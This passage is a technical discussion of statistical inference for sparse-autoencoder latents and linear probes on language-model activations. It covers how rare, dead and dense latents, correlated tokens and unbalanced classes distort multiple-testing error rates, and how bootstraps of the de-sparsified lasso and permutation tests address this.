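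Simon and colleagues could train an autoencoder with no dead latents for every language model they tried, but other groups report many. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that about 20% of latents are dead in standard autoencoders with 4,096 latents. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports 77.4% dead in one layer of Qwen3-8B with 16,000 latents, and 89.4% with three times as many. A different scoring rule brought the figure down to 28.2%.

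Dead latents do not harm the statistics if the analyst drops them. Removing 77% of 16,000 latents lowers the Bonferroni critical value from about 4.7 to 4.4. However, a latent silent in 500 documents may just be rare. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a single batch often makes rare latents look dead, and counts activity over at least ten million tokens instead. Five hundred documents of 200 tokens contain only 100,000 tokens. An analyst who drops silent latents should therefore write that the sample had no information about them, not that they are unrelated to the label.

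Dense latents are at the other extreme. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) define them as latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. In the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, they found that 21 dense latents, or 20% of the total, promote or suppress words with a particular first letter, which implies about a hundred dense latents in that layer. When they removed the directions that dense latents span and trained a new autoencoder, almost no dense latents appeared, so density seems to come from the model and not from a training accident. Training choices still matter, because McDougall and colleagues penalise frequent latents, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the penalty prevented them from forming.

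Dense latents have a small B and suit the bootstrap well. A yes-or-no indicator per document is a poor summary of them, because a latent that fires on 10% of tokens will fire at least once in almost every document of 200 tokens. The latent's mean activation over the document is more informative.

### Very large activations

A few dimensions of a language model's activations take very large values. In 20 of 24 recent open models, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, found values that were both above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median in the same token's activations. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the largest value was 696,320 and the median was 31.2. Other models have much smaller maxima. Those listed for the four Qwen3.5 models lie between 122 and 956, and *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maxima of 30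 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model.

These figures are less of a problem for the bootstrap than they sound, because they compare one dimension with the others in the same token, while the bootstrap only requires that a dimension not vary too wildly between documents. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) reports that the large values occur in a few fixed dimensions, often on the first token or on delimiters such as full stops. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the affected token's activations hardly change from one input to another. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds large values in every token's activations in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. In either case, subtracting the mean removes a value that is the same in all documents, and studentising removes differences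 in scale.

Averaging over tokens can bring the problem back. Suppose a neuron has the value 10,000 on the first token of every document. This adds 100 to the mean activation of a 100-token document but only 25 to that of a 400-token document. If toxic documents tend to be shorter, the neuron will show a large and statistically genuine difference between the classes, but only because of length. Leaving the first token out of the average fixes this case. Delimiters are harder to handle because their number also differs between kinds of text.

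### Which standard error to use for a rare latent

Suppose that 50 of 500 documents are positive, and that a latent unrelated to the label fires in exactly three documents. The chance that all three are positive is

$$\frac{50}{500}\times\frac{49}{499}\times\frac{48}{498} = 0.00095,$$

and the estimated difference in firing rates is then 3/50 − 0 = 0.06.

A pooled standard error assumes that both classes have the same variance. The overall firing rate is 0.006, so the standard error is √(0.006 × 0.994 × (1/50 + 1/450)) = 0.0115, and the t statistic is 5.2. This exceeds the critical value of 4.56 for 10,000 candidates, so the analyst falsely reports the latent. A normal variable would be this far from zero in about two of every ten million draws, but this latent's t statistic is that large in about one of every thousand datasets. With 1,000 independent latents of this kind, the analyst would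 falsely report at least one in 61% of datasets.

The multiplier bootstrap computes its standard error from the contributions of individual documents, so it estimates the variance separately in each class. All the firing is in the positive class, where the variance is 0.06 × 0.94. The standard error is √(0.06 × 0.94/50) = 0.034 and t is only 1.8, so the analyst reports nothing.

The value is low because a latent that fires in k documents cannot have a t much larger than √k. Its estimated effect is a sum of k terms, and its standard error is close to the square root of the sum of their squares. The sum can be at most √k times that square root. The same limit applies to extreme values. If a single document accounts for nearly all of a latent's variation, t will be about 1 at most, and the document is more likely to hide a real effect than to create a false one.

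The same standard error fails badly when a latent never fires in the smaller class. Suppose a latent unrelated to the label fires in 25 of the 500 documents. The chance that none of the 25 is positive is 6.7%. If that happens, the estimated variance in the positive class is zero, so only the 450 negative documents contribute to the standard error, which is 0.011. The estimated difference is −0.056, and t is −5.1.

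| Latent unrelated to the label | Chance of this outcome | t, pooled | t, from contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires in 3 documents, all positive | 0.00095 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| Fires in 25 documents, none positive | 0.067 | −1.7 | −5.1 |

Neither standard error is safe when some latents are rare and the classes are unbalanced. Requiring latents to be fairly common does not solve the problem. A latent that fires in 100 of the 500 documents will fire in at most two of the 50 positive ones with probability 0.0008, and so few firings are enough for a false report. The Bonferroni limit on the error probability for each of 10,000 candidates is only 0.000005. Even when activations are normally distributed, the variance estimate from 50 positive documents is noisy enough to raise the false-alarm rate over 10,000 independent candidates from the intended 5% to more than 20%.

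Balanced classes avoid most of this. With 250 documents in each class, a latent would need about 20 firings, all in one class, to reach 4.56. An unrelated latent that fires in 20 documents has about a one-in-a-million chance of doing so.

Intervals for the firing rate itself have the same weakness, even without classes. Suppose a latent fires on 2% of documents in the population. If it fires on only two of 500 sampled documents, the estimated rate is 0.4% with a standard error of 0.28%, so the interval ends at 1.7%, below the true rate. If it fires on three, the interval just reaches 2%. The interval therefore misses the true rate whenever the latent fires on at most two documents. The probability of this is 0.0026, about 500 times the allowance of 0.000005. With 1,000 such latents firing independently, at least one interval would miss in 93% of datasets.

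Recomputing the standard errors in every resample detects some of these failures, but it can make the test much stricter for every candidate. Suppose a latent fires in three positive documents and 22 negative ones. About 5% of resamples will contain none of its three positive documents. In those resamples, the standard error shrinks sharply and the recomputed effect lies nearly six standard errors from the original. With thousands of such latents, nearly every resample will produce a large maximum, which raises the critical value for all candidates, including those that fire often and don't need a higher one.

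### Simulations with real latents

Carlson tested the multiplier bootstrap on real latents by drawing 2,000 datasets at each sample size from the survey answers and assigning placebo treatments. The bootstrap produced too many false reports only when the sample size was the smallest, 150 answers, and the aim was to avoid any false report. Otherwise it produced fewer than the nominal rate allows.

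Carlson suggests that very rare latents may make the procedure conservative, since their t statistics have lighter tails than the normal distribution that the bootstrap assigns to them. Because of the √k limit, a latent that fires in nine answers can hardly exceed t = 3, but the bootstrap simulates it as a normal variable that sometimes reaches 4.56, which raises the critical value unnecessarily. When Carlson kept only latents present in 1 to 99% of answers, the procedure became noticeably less conservative in the larger samples.

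This is good evidence for experiments like Carlson's, in which the original researchers assigned a third of respondents to each group. It is much weaker evidence for a search with 50 positive documents and 450 negative ones, where a latent can easily fire on none of the positive documents.

### Tokens from one document are not separate examples

Tokens from one document share a topic, an author and usually a label, so 500 documents of 200 tokens each do not provide 100,000 independent examples. Sun and colleagues found latents in the middle layers that fire on long runs of consecutive tokens and seem to track the passage's topic.

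If two tokens from the same document have correlation ρ, and each document has m tokens and one label, the variance of an average over tokens is

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

times what it would be with independent tokens. For m = 200 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 20.9. The 100,000 tokens then carry as much information as about 4,800 independent ones. A standard error that ignores the correlation is too small by a factor of √20.9, or 4.6, so an estimate that appears to be 4.56 standard errors from zero is really only 1.0 standard errors away. About 32% of unrelated latents would pass that threshold, which means 3,200 false reports among 10,000 candidates. Even a correlation of 0.01, too small for most people to notice, turns 4.56 into 2.6 and produces about 80 false reports.

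The remedy is to compute one number per document and resample whole documents. To compare autoencoders in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) average over the tokens in each document, then draw documents with replacement, keeping each document's values for all latents together. Their theory holds the number of latents fixed while the number of documents grows, so it does not by itself justify using 500 documents for 10,000 latents, but the document can still serve as the resampling unit in that setting.

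Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, resample whole proteins because the residues within a protein are not independent. One of their latents fires 114 times as often on a particular three-residue motif as on the same amino acid elsewhere, with a 95% interval from 68 to 178. The interval is wide despite the dataset's 196,175 residues because the motif occurs only 23 times.

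Prompts written from a template raise the same issue one level up. If 500 prompts come from 50 templates, the ten prompts in each template share most of their wording. The analyst should then add up the contributions within each template, draw one random multiplier per template, and use the standard error

$$s_j = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_g \Big(\sum_{i\in g}\psi_{ij}\Big)^2},$$

where g runs over templates and ψ_ij is the centred contribution of prompt i to candidate j. The number of independent examples is now 50, so everything said about small samples applies with n = 50. Chunks of one long document, turns of one conversation and paraphrases of one question need the same treatment.

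A better design is to write both a positive and a negative prompt from every template and use the difference within each template as a single example. This cancels whatever the shared wording adds to both prompts and balances the classes.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to drop latents that fire in too few documents. With 50 positive and 450 negative documents, an indicator needs at least 15 firings before the bootstrap's t can reach 4.56. With 250 in each class, it needs 20. Dropping latents below these counts loses no discoveries the bootstrap would have made and lowers the critical value for the rest. Jedryszek and Crook similarly require 20 firing residues before they call a latent specific to one amino acid.

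The count must include all documents, whatever their label. A rule such as "fires in at least five positive documents" is more likely to keep latents that look associated with the label by chance, so the error rate no longer holds. With a minimum count, the conclusions cover only the latents that remain. In a safety application, the excluded latents may be the ones of most interest, because a latent for a rare behaviour should fire rarely. A minimum count also does not correct the error from unbalanced classes, as the latent with 100 firings shows.

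**Bounded transforms.** An analyst can limit extreme values by clipping activations at a high percentile (computed on both classes together), taking logarithms, or recording only whether the latent fired. Carlson uses yes-or-no indicators, partly because researchers do not understand well what activation strength means. These transforms help with neurons and dense latents that occasionally take huge values. They can do little about rarity, since an indicator with firing rate q still has B of about 1/√q. They also change what the analyst is testing. An indicator would miss a latent that fires in the same share of toxic and non-toxic documents but much more strongly in the toxic ones.

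For yes-or-no indicators, Fisher's exact test computes the probability of the observed split directly, without a standard error or normal approximation, as in the calculation that gave 0.00095. With a Bonferroni correction for 10,000 candidates, a latent that fires in six documents is significant if all six are positive (probability 0.00000075), whereas the bootstrap needs 15. If a minimum count leaves only 3,000 candidates, five documents are enough. A latent that fires in no positive documents would need more than 100 firings, because with so few positive documents its absence from them is weak evidence.

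Exact intervals are also available for firing rates. For the latent that fired twice in 500 documents, the exact interval extends to 3.6% instead of 1.7%, so it covers the true rate of 2%. However, exact methods of this kind apply only to counts, and Bonferroni ignores the correlation between latents.

**Permuting the labels.** A permutation test keeps that correlation and works for any kind of activation. The analyst repeatedly shuffles the labels among the documents, recomputes every candidate's statistic, and records the maximum. As in the bootstrap, these maxima determine the critical value. The computation takes about as long as the bootstrap.

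If the label is unrelated to the activations, the real assignment of labels to documents is as likely as any shuffled one. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5% for any number of documents, any number of candidates and any tail behavior of the activations, apart from ties and rounding, which the analyst can handle conservatively. This bound still holds if the analyst requires a minimum firing count that ignores labels, because shuffling the labels doesn't change the count.

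The analyst must shuffle labels in the same units they would resample. Shuffling labels among tokens would destroy the dependence within documents and bring back the 3,200 false reports. The analyst shuffles labels among whole templates if all prompts from a template share a label, or within each template if it has both labels. Even ten templates can be enough. If five are positive, there are 252 possible assignments, so the smallest possible p-value for a two-sided maximum is 2/252, or 0.008. That is below 5% regardless of the number of candidates, although only a very clear effect will reach it.

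Rare latents can still reduce the test's power. Suppose that there are 50 positive and 450 negative documents, and that 1,000 of the 10,000 latents fire in four documents each. If these latents are independent, at least one of them fires only in positive documents in about 9% of shuffles, which gives a pooled t of 6.0. The critical value must therefore be at least 6.0 for every candidate, instead of about 4.56. The analyst can prevent this by setting a minimum count, or can instead convert each statistic to an exact p-value and record the smallest p-value in each shuffle, which accounts for each latent's firing rate.

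The permutation test also has a stronger null hypothesis than most reports mention. It tests whether a candidate's activations have the same distribution in both classes, not just the same mean. When some candidates are truly related to the label, the test controls the familywise error rate only if the joint distribution of all the unrelated candidates is also the same in both classes.

The difference matters most when the classes are unbalanced. Suppose that a neuron has the same mean in both classes, but its standard deviation is 2 in the 50 positive documents and 1 in the 450 negative ones. The difference in means then varies 1.7 times as much as it does in the shuffled data, so a critical value of 4.56 acts like 2.7. With 1,000 such neurons, the analyst would report about seven. The distributions of these neurons do differ between the classes, but it would be wrong to conclude that the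 neurons are more active on positive documents. With equal class sizes, the variance of the difference in means is the same in the actual and shuffled data for large samples, and the problem largely disappears. Using a separate variance for each class in the statistic also helps in large samples, but it makes rare latents look extreme in shuffles where they never fire in the smaller class, which raises the critical value again.

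A permutation test gives a list of candidates but no intervals. Getting intervals from it requires an assumption about how activations would look if the effect were, say, 0.3 instead of zero. The usual assumption is that every positive document shifts by the same amount, which cannot be true of a latent that is exactly zero in most documents. If the classes are reasonably balanced, an analyst who needs both can use the permutation test to decide which candidates to report and the bootstrap to compute intervals for those that fire often.

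## Bootstrapping a joint probe with more coefficients than examples

Joint coefficients are the weights in one linear probe that contains all the candidates. The usual model for them is

$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^p x_{ij}\,\beta_j + \varepsilon_i ,$$

where y_i is the label or score of text i, x_ij is the activation of latent j on that text, β_j is the latent's joint coefficient, and ε_i is an error with mean zero. (Subtracting the means from labels and activations removes the intercept.)

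### Why ordinary fits and their bootstraps fail

Least squares chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors. With 500 texts and 10,000 latents, the activations form a 500 × 10,000 matrix X, whose rank is at most 500. At least 9,500 independent directions v therefore satisfy Xv = 0, and adding any of them to the coefficients leaves the predictions for all 500 texts unchanged. The textbook formula requires the inverse of XᵀX, which does not exist here.

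If an analyst picks one solution by convention, such as the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, it will fit all 500 labels exactly and its residuals will be zero. Resampling these residuals would reproduce the same labels in every bootstrap draw, so every interval would have a width of zero.

The problems start well before p reaches n. In *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, El Karoui and Purdom (2016) studied regressions in which p is below n but a sizeable fraction of it. In simulations with 500 examples and normally distributed data, both standard bootstraps failed to give a valid 95% interval for even one coefficient chosen in advance.

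The residual bootstrap keeps the activations fixed, adds randomly drawn residuals to the fitted values, and refits. With least squares, its intervals missed the true coefficient in 10 to 15% of datasets when p was 30% of n, and in about 20% when p was half of n. The cause is overfitting, which leaves the residuals with only 1 − p/n times the variance of the true errors. At p/n = 0.5, this makes the intervals 0.71 times their proper width, which alone would produce a miss rate of 17%. Rescaling each residual to the right variance fixes least squares, but El Karoui and Purdom found that the analogous correction for robust regression did not help.

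The pairs bootstrap draws whole examples with replacement. It errs in the other direction, giving intervals too wide to be informative. One reason is that a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so a regression with p/n = 0.5 effectively becomes one with p/n = 0.79. If p/n is above 0.63, a typical resample has fewer distinct examples than coefficients, so least squares has no unique solution.

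*Finite Sample Valid Inference via Calibrated Bootstrap* (2024) reports the same two errors at p/n = 0.3 for every sample size in its simulations. According to *Diffusion Bootstrap for High-Dimensional Linear Models* (2026), the classical guarantees hold for the residual bootstrap only if p²/n shrinks to zero, and for the pairs bootstrap only if p^(1+δ)/n shrinks to zero for some δ > 0. With 500 examples, p²/n reaches about 1 at 22 candidates.

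The lasso copes with p > n by penalising the size of the coefficients. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(y_i-\sum_j x_{ij}b_j\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_j |b_j| ,$$

which sets most coefficients to exactly zero and shrinks the others. Bootstrapping the lasso estimate directly fails too. *Bootstrapping Lasso in Generalized Linear Models* (2024) recounts that Chatterjee and Lahiri proved the failure of the residual bootstrap in 2010 and published a modified version a year later.

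Suppose a latent is uncorrelated with the others, its true coefficient is two standard errors, and the penalty zeroes any estimate within four standard errors of zero. The lasso estimate is then zero in about 98% of datasets. In those datasets, the residual bootstrap generates new labels from a model in which the coefficient is zero, and nearly every refit returns zero again. The interval therefore shrinks to the single point zero and misses the true value.

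Statisticians call such an estimator super-efficient. It is extremely accurate when the true coefficient is exactly zero, but in exchange it is inaccurate when the coefficient is small and non-zero. Some modified bootstraps avoid the problem by assuming that every non-zero coefficient is large. Dezeure, Bühlmann and Zhang (2016), in *High-dimensional simultaneous inference with the bootstrap*, object that the inference is meant to find out which coefficients are large, and they instead bootstrap a different estimator, the de-sparsified lasso.

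### The de-sparsified lasso

When there are fewer latents than examples, an analyst can compute the least-squares coefficient for latent j by first regressing its activations X_j on those of all the other latents. The residual V_j is the part of X_j that the other latents can't predict, and the coefficient is V_jᵀy / V_jᵀX_j. If latents outnumber examples, the other latents predict X_j perfectly, so V_j is zero and the formula becomes 0/0.

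The de-sparsified lasso replaces V_j with the residual from a penalised regression and then corrects for the bias that this introduces.

1. Fit a lasso of the labels on all the candidates. Call its coefficients β̂.
2. For each candidate j, fit a lasso of X_j on all the other candidates, with penalty λ_X, and keep the residual Z_j. The penalty prevents a perfect fit, so Z_j is not zero.
3. Compute the projection Z_jᵀy / Z_jᵀX_j. Substituting the linear model for y gives

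$$\frac{Z_j^\top y}{Z_j^\top X_j} = \beta_j + \sum_{k\ne j}\frac{Z_j^\top X_k}{Z_j^\top X_j}\,\beta_k + \frac{Z_j^\top\varepsilon}{Z_j^\top X_j} .$$

4. The middle term is a bias from the other candidates. Estimate it by putting β̂_k in place of β_k, and subtract it. The result simplifies to

$$\hat b_j = \hat\beta_j + \frac{Z_j^\top (y-X\hat\beta)}{Z_j^\top X_j} .$$

The estimate is thus the lasso coefficient plus a correction computed from the lasso's own residuals. It is almost never exactly zero, hence the name. Its error has two parts:

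$$\hat b_j-\beta_j = \underbrace{\frac{Z_j^\top\varepsilon}{Z_j^\top X_j}}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k\ne j}\frac{Z_j^\top X_k}{Z_j^\top X_j}\,(\beta_k-\hat\beta_k)}_{\text{remainder}} .$$

An example with two latents and no noise isolates the remainder. Least squares would work with so few latents, but the arithmetic is the same with 10,000. Suppose latents 1 and 2 have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and the label equals latent 2 exactly, so the true coefficients are 0 and 1. With both penalties at 0.4, the lasso returns 0 and 0.8. The residual for latent 1 is Z₁ = X₁ − 0.6X₂, and the projection in step 3 gives 0.20/0.52 = 0.385, all of it bias from latent 2. Step 4 subtracts 0.385 × 0.8 = 0.308, which leaves an error of 0.077 because the lasso underestimated latent 2's coefficient by 0.2. For latent 2, the same steps give exactly 1, so the correction removes the shrinkage.

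In general, the remainder is a product of two small numbers. The first is bounded by the optimality conditions for the lasso in step 2, which keep |Z_jᵀX_k|/n at or below λ_X/2 for every other candidate k, and λ_X is usually of order √(log p/n). The second is the total error of the first lasso, Σ|β_k − β̂_k|, which is of order s0√(log p/n), where s0 is the number of truly non-zero coefficients. The remainder is therefore of order s0 log p/n. The noise is of order 1/√n, so the method needs enough sparsity to make s0 log p/√n small. Otherwise the remainder is not negligible beside the noise, as *Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression* (Smith, 2026) explains in a review of the theory.

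When the remainder is negligible, the error is an average over texts, as it was for per-candidate effects. Text i contributes

$$\psi_{ij}=\frac{Z_{ij}\,\varepsilon_i}{Z_j^\top X_j/n},$$

and the analyst estimates ε_i by the lasso residual. The standard error is again √(Σψ²)/n, apart from a small correction for the number of non-zero lasso coefficients. Dezeure and colleagues call this the robust standard error, because it remains valid when some texts have larger errors than others.

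Duplicate latents make the method fail without any visible sign. Suppose latents A and B from the earlier example, which have identical activations and weights that should sum to 2, are uncorrelated with every other latent. Regressing A on B with a penalty leaves a residual proportional to A, so the projection for A returns the total weight, 2. Step 4 then subtracts the weight the lasso put on B. If the lasso happened to put 1.9 on A and nothing on B, the final estimates are 2 for A and 0.1 for B. If it had put the 1.9 on B instead, the estimates would be reversed. The standard error is the same as for a latent with no duplicate, so A could get a narrow interval far from zero even though A and B are indistinguishable in the data. Checking for near-duplicates before fitting is therefore essential.

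### What each bootstrap resamples

All three bootstraps that Dezeure and colleagues propose start from the residuals of the first lasso. In each draw, they create new labels and recompute the estimates and standard errors, and then calculate

$$T_j^* = \frac{\hat b_j^*-\hat\beta_j}{s_j^*}$$

for every candidate. The formula subtracts the lasso coefficient β̂_j because that is the true value in the simulated data. The largest |T_j*| over all candidates gives the critical value, as for per-candidate effects.

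The residual bootstrap randomly draws errors from the centred lasso residuals and adds them to the fitted values Xβ̂, so any text can receive any other text's residual.

The wild bootstrap applies the multiplier bootstrap to regression errors. It keeps each residual with its own text and multiplies it by a random number. Dezeure and colleagues recommend non-normal multipliers when the errors are skewed, because normal multipliers make the noise term exactly normal in every draw.

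The paired bootstrap of Dezeure and colleagues resamples whole texts, each with its label, its activations and its entries in the residuals Z_j. Lasso residuals, unlike least-squares residuals, are correlated with the activations, so the analyst has to remove that correlation from every column first. Otherwise, the simulated data would have the wrong true coefficients. In limited tests, Dezeure and colleagues found that this version might not perform as well as the wild bootstrap.

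In *Simultaneous Inference for High-dimensional Linear Models*, Zhang and Cheng (2016) independently developed a method that needs less computation and bootstraps only the noise term. In each draw, they multiply Z_ij (suitably scaled) by a normal random number and by a single estimate of the error's standard deviation, then sum over texts, without refitting the lasso. In theory, leaving out the remainder loses nothing, because it disappears in large samples.

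The remainder is still present in small samples. When the analyst refits everything, the second lasso shrinks β̂ much as the first shrank β, so each simulated estimate has its own remainder and the bootstrap distribution shifts accordingly. Zhang and Cheng's draws don't include a remainder, so their distribution lacks this shift.

An analyst who wants only a list of non-zero coefficients can use the Westfall-Young adjustment. It generates the simulated labels from the errors alone, as if every coefficient were zero, and records the largest absolute t statistic in each draw. Each candidate's adjusted p-value is the share of the same maxima that exceed its |t|. The adjustment controls the familywise error rate if the maximum |t| over the candidates whose true coefficients are zero has the same distribution whether or not other coefficients are zero. This condition holds in large samples under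 the assumptions below.

Using the maximum also requires fewer draws. A Bonferroni correction for 4,088 candidates requires estimating each candidate's tail at a probability of 0.000012, and a value that extreme appears on average once in about 80,000 draws. Estimating the 95th percentile of the maximum takes only about a thousand draws.

### What the theory assumes

The next table lists the conditions under which Dezeure and colleagues prove that the wild bootstrap works for a large group. G is the group of candidates that receive simultaneous intervals, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and a ≪ b means that a/b shrinks to zero as n grows.

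| Assumption | In symbols | Why the method needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Few non-zero coefficients | s0 ≪ √n / (log p · √log\|G\|) | Makes the remainder negligible for every candidate in G at once |
| A group that is not too large | log\|G\| ≪ n^(1/7) | Makes the maximum of the noise terms behave like a normal maximum |
| Bounded activations | \|x_ij\| ≤ C | Prevents a single text from dominating an estimate |
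| Errors without very heavy tails | E(ε_i⁴) ≤ C | The same |
| No candidate nearly determined by the others | Smallest eigenvalue of Σ stays above a positive constant | Rules out near-duplicates |
| Limited total weight when predicting a candidate from the others | Σ_k≠j \|(Σ⁻¹)_jk\| ≤ C | Lets the lasso in step 2 find a good residual Z_j |

Under the last assumption, every other candidate can help predict candidate j as long as the weights have a bounded sum. Zhang and Cheng instead limit how many weights can be non-zero, which is more restrictive. Their condition on s0 is the same when G contains all the candidates.

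With 500 texts and 10,000 candidates, the right-hand side of the first condition, on sparsity, is 0.8, so even one non-zero coefficient exceeds it. Restricting the intervals to 20 candidates chosen in advance raises it only to 1.4, because it still depends on log p. The two sides of the second condition are 9.2 and 2.4. This condition comes from the original max-statistic theorem of 2012, so the sharper results since then would probably relax it. They would not affect the sparsity condition, which comes from the remainder.

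As with the rates for per-candidate effects, the method may still work when these conditions are not met, but the theory does not guarantee it at this sample size. Whether real probes are sparse is a separate question.

### Binary labels

Suppose the label is 1 for toxic texts and 0 for others, and text i has probability π_i of being toxic given its activations. The error is 1 − π_i with probability π_i and −π_i otherwise, so its variance is π_i(1 − π_i). The variance is 0.25 for an ambiguous text with π_i = 0.5 and 0.0475 for a clear one with π_i = 0.05. Statisticians call errors with unequal variances heteroscedastic, and binary labels have such errors whenever the activations predict the label at all.

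The residual bootstrap reassigns residuals at random, so every text has the same error variance in the simulated data. This doesn't matter for a single coefficient in large samples, because dividing by the robust standard error puts the real and simulated statistics on the same scale. It is a problem when testing many coefficients at once, because the correlations between the simulated estimates are wrong.

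For example, suppose that 16% of the texts are ambiguous and the rest are clear, with the variances just given, and that the residuals Z_j and Z_k of two candidates take only the values 1 and −1, agreeing on clear texts and disagreeing on ambiguous ones. The residual bootstrap counts every text equally, so the correlation between the two simulated estimates is 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68. But each ambiguous text contributes about five times as much variance as a clear one, so the true correlation is almost exactly zero. The bootstrap treats uncorrelated estimates as correlated, which makes the critical value too low. The opposite pattern would make it too high. Neither more draws nor more data would correct these errors.

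The wild bootstrap avoids this because each text keeps its own residual, so ambiguous texts keep their larger errors. Dezeure and colleagues prove that its simultaneous intervals are valid in large samples even when the error variances are unequal. Binary labels also satisfy the condition on the errors' tails, since the errors lie between −1 and 1.

With more candidates than texts, a linear model of the probabilities is not a real restriction, even though a probability cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1. If X has rank 500, then for any 500 probabilities there is a set of coefficients that reproduces them exactly. Dezeure and colleagues say that no general result establishes whether any such set is sparse.

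### How the intervals perform in simulations

Dezeure and colleagues use 100 examples, 500 candidates and three non-zero coefficients in their main simulations. The correlation between candidates is 0.9 for neighbours and falls with distance. To check ordinary 95% intervals for single coefficients, they fixed the activations and coefficients and simulated 100 sets of labels.

With normal errors, the de-sparsified lasso without a bootstrap was noticeably biased for some coefficients, and their intervals covered the truth too rarely. Many other intervals covered it too often. The residual bootstrap of the whole estimator brought coverage closer to 95% without lengthening the intervals. Bootstrapping only the noise term, as Zhang and Cheng do, brought no improvement. With strongly skewed chi-squared errors, coverage without a bootstrap got worse, while the bootstrapped intervals did as well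 as before.

Dezeure and colleagues tested errors with unequal variances on a smaller problem, with 50 examples, 250 candidates and no real effects. Intervals based on an ordinary standard error had very poor coverage for many coefficients. With the robust standard error, average coverage was 95.9% without a bootstrap and 95.1% with one, so the choice of standard error affected coverage far more than the bootstrap did.

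In the same problem, all the methods controlled the familywise error rate adequately, and the residual and wild bootstraps gave almost identical results. The residual bootstrap's failure is proven in theory but did not show up in this example. The wild bootstrap is still the better choice for binary labels, since it takes no more computation.

Zhang and Cheng tested simultaneous intervals directly and found that coverage depended heavily on sparsity. They also used 100 examples, with up to 500 candidates, and gave either 3 or 15 of them non-zero coefficients. The next table shows, for 500 candidates, how often nominal 95% intervals covered every coefficient in the group. Each range spans the results for two error distributions, one heavy-tailed and one skewed.

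| Non-zero coefficients | Correlation between candidates | Group of non-zero coefficients only, studentised | All 500, studentised | All 500, not studentised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 for neighbours, fading with distance | 77% | 95–96% | 94–96% |
| 3 | 0.8 for every pair | 90–92% | 91–93% | 92–94% |
| 15 | 0.9 for neighbours, fading with distance | 32–34% | 74–76% | 86% |
| 15 | 0.8 for every pair | 34–35% | 47–49% | 81–83% |

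The intervals for all 500 candidates work well with three non-zero coefficients, although the sparsity condition would limit the number of non-zero coefficients to 0.65. They fail badly when there are fifteen. Zhang and Cheng connect the failure to the remainder. Its largest value generally grows with the number of non-zero coefficients, and a bootstrap of the noise term cannot detect that growth.

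Coverage is worse for the smaller group because its critical value is lower. Intervals for three coefficients are about 0.6 times as wide as intervals for 500, so the remainder more easily makes them miss the true values. The misses are also mostly on coefficients that are truly non-zero. In the third row, the intervals covered all 485 zero coefficients in at least 99% of datasets. A researcher with such data would rarely report a latent that has no joint effect, but would often give the wrong size for a real effect.

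### How much narrower the bootstrap makes the intervals

Dezeure and colleagues measure the gain over Bonferroni by finding the number of independent tests for which Bonferroni would give the same critical value as the bootstrap. In their simulations with 500 candidates, that number was often about 300. They saw no difference in power, which is unsurprising because the critical value falls only from 3.89 to about 3.76.

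They then took activations from real datasets, mostly gene-expression measurements, and simulated the labels from known coefficients with normal errors of equal variance. The next table gives the median number of equivalent tests for six datasets and the critical values derived from it.

| Dataset | Candidates | Equivalent tests | Bonferroni critical value | Bootstrap critical value | Reduction in width | Bootstrap FWER |
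|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 2,000 | 655 | 4.21 | 3.96 | 6% | 0.03 |
| Lymphoma | 4,026 | 1,083 | 4.37 | 4.07 | 7% | 0.05 |
| Riboflavin | 4,088 | 1,264 | 4.37 | 4.11 | 6% | 0.02 |
| Brain | 5,597 | 886 | 4.44 | 4.03 | 9% | 0.06 |
| Prostate | 6,033 | 2,466 | 4.46 | 4.26 | 4% | 0.06 |
| Breast | 7,129 | 1,162 | 4.49 | 4.09 | 9% | 0.05 |

For the lymphoma data, the 4,026 tests behave like 1,083, and the familywise error rate is at its intended level of 0.05. The intervals are only about 7% narrower than Bonferroni's, which would need 15% more examples to match them. The Bonferroni-Holm method (a step-down version of Bonferroni) was stricter than necessary on these data, with a median familywise error rate of 0.01.

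The gain may be even smaller with binary labels. The gains in the table come from the ordinary standard error, which assumes equal variances. With the robust standard error, Dezeure and colleagues report that the gain is often marginal, and they found no gain over Bonferroni in one simulated example. For a probe trained on toxic and non-toxic texts, better coverage is therefore a stronger reason to bootstrap than narrower intervals.

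### A real dataset with no discoveries

The riboflavin dataset has dimensions similar to those of a small interpretability study. It has 71 bacterial samples, each with 4,088 gene-expression levels and a measured rate of vitamin B2 production. Neither the de-sparsified lasso with Bonferroni-Holm nor the bootstrap with the Westfall-Young adjustment rejected any null hypothesis at the 5% level.

To find out how strong an effect must be to be detected, Dezeure and colleagues added a multiple c of one gene's expression to the measured production rates and tested that gene, repeating this for each of the 4,088 genes. The bootstrap detected the added effect almost every time when c was above 2.5, and it detected effects at smaller values of c than Bonferroni-Holm did. The true coefficients in the original data are unknown, so the experiment measures sensitivity but not the rate of false positives.

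Smith reanalysed the same data with a different correction, which Javanmard and Montanari proposed in 2014. It replaces the regressions in step 2 with a direct search for the weights that minimise the variance of each estimate while keeping the remainder bounded. With this method, Smith reports narrower intervals and several genes that are significant across the whole dataset, including ARGF and LYSC.

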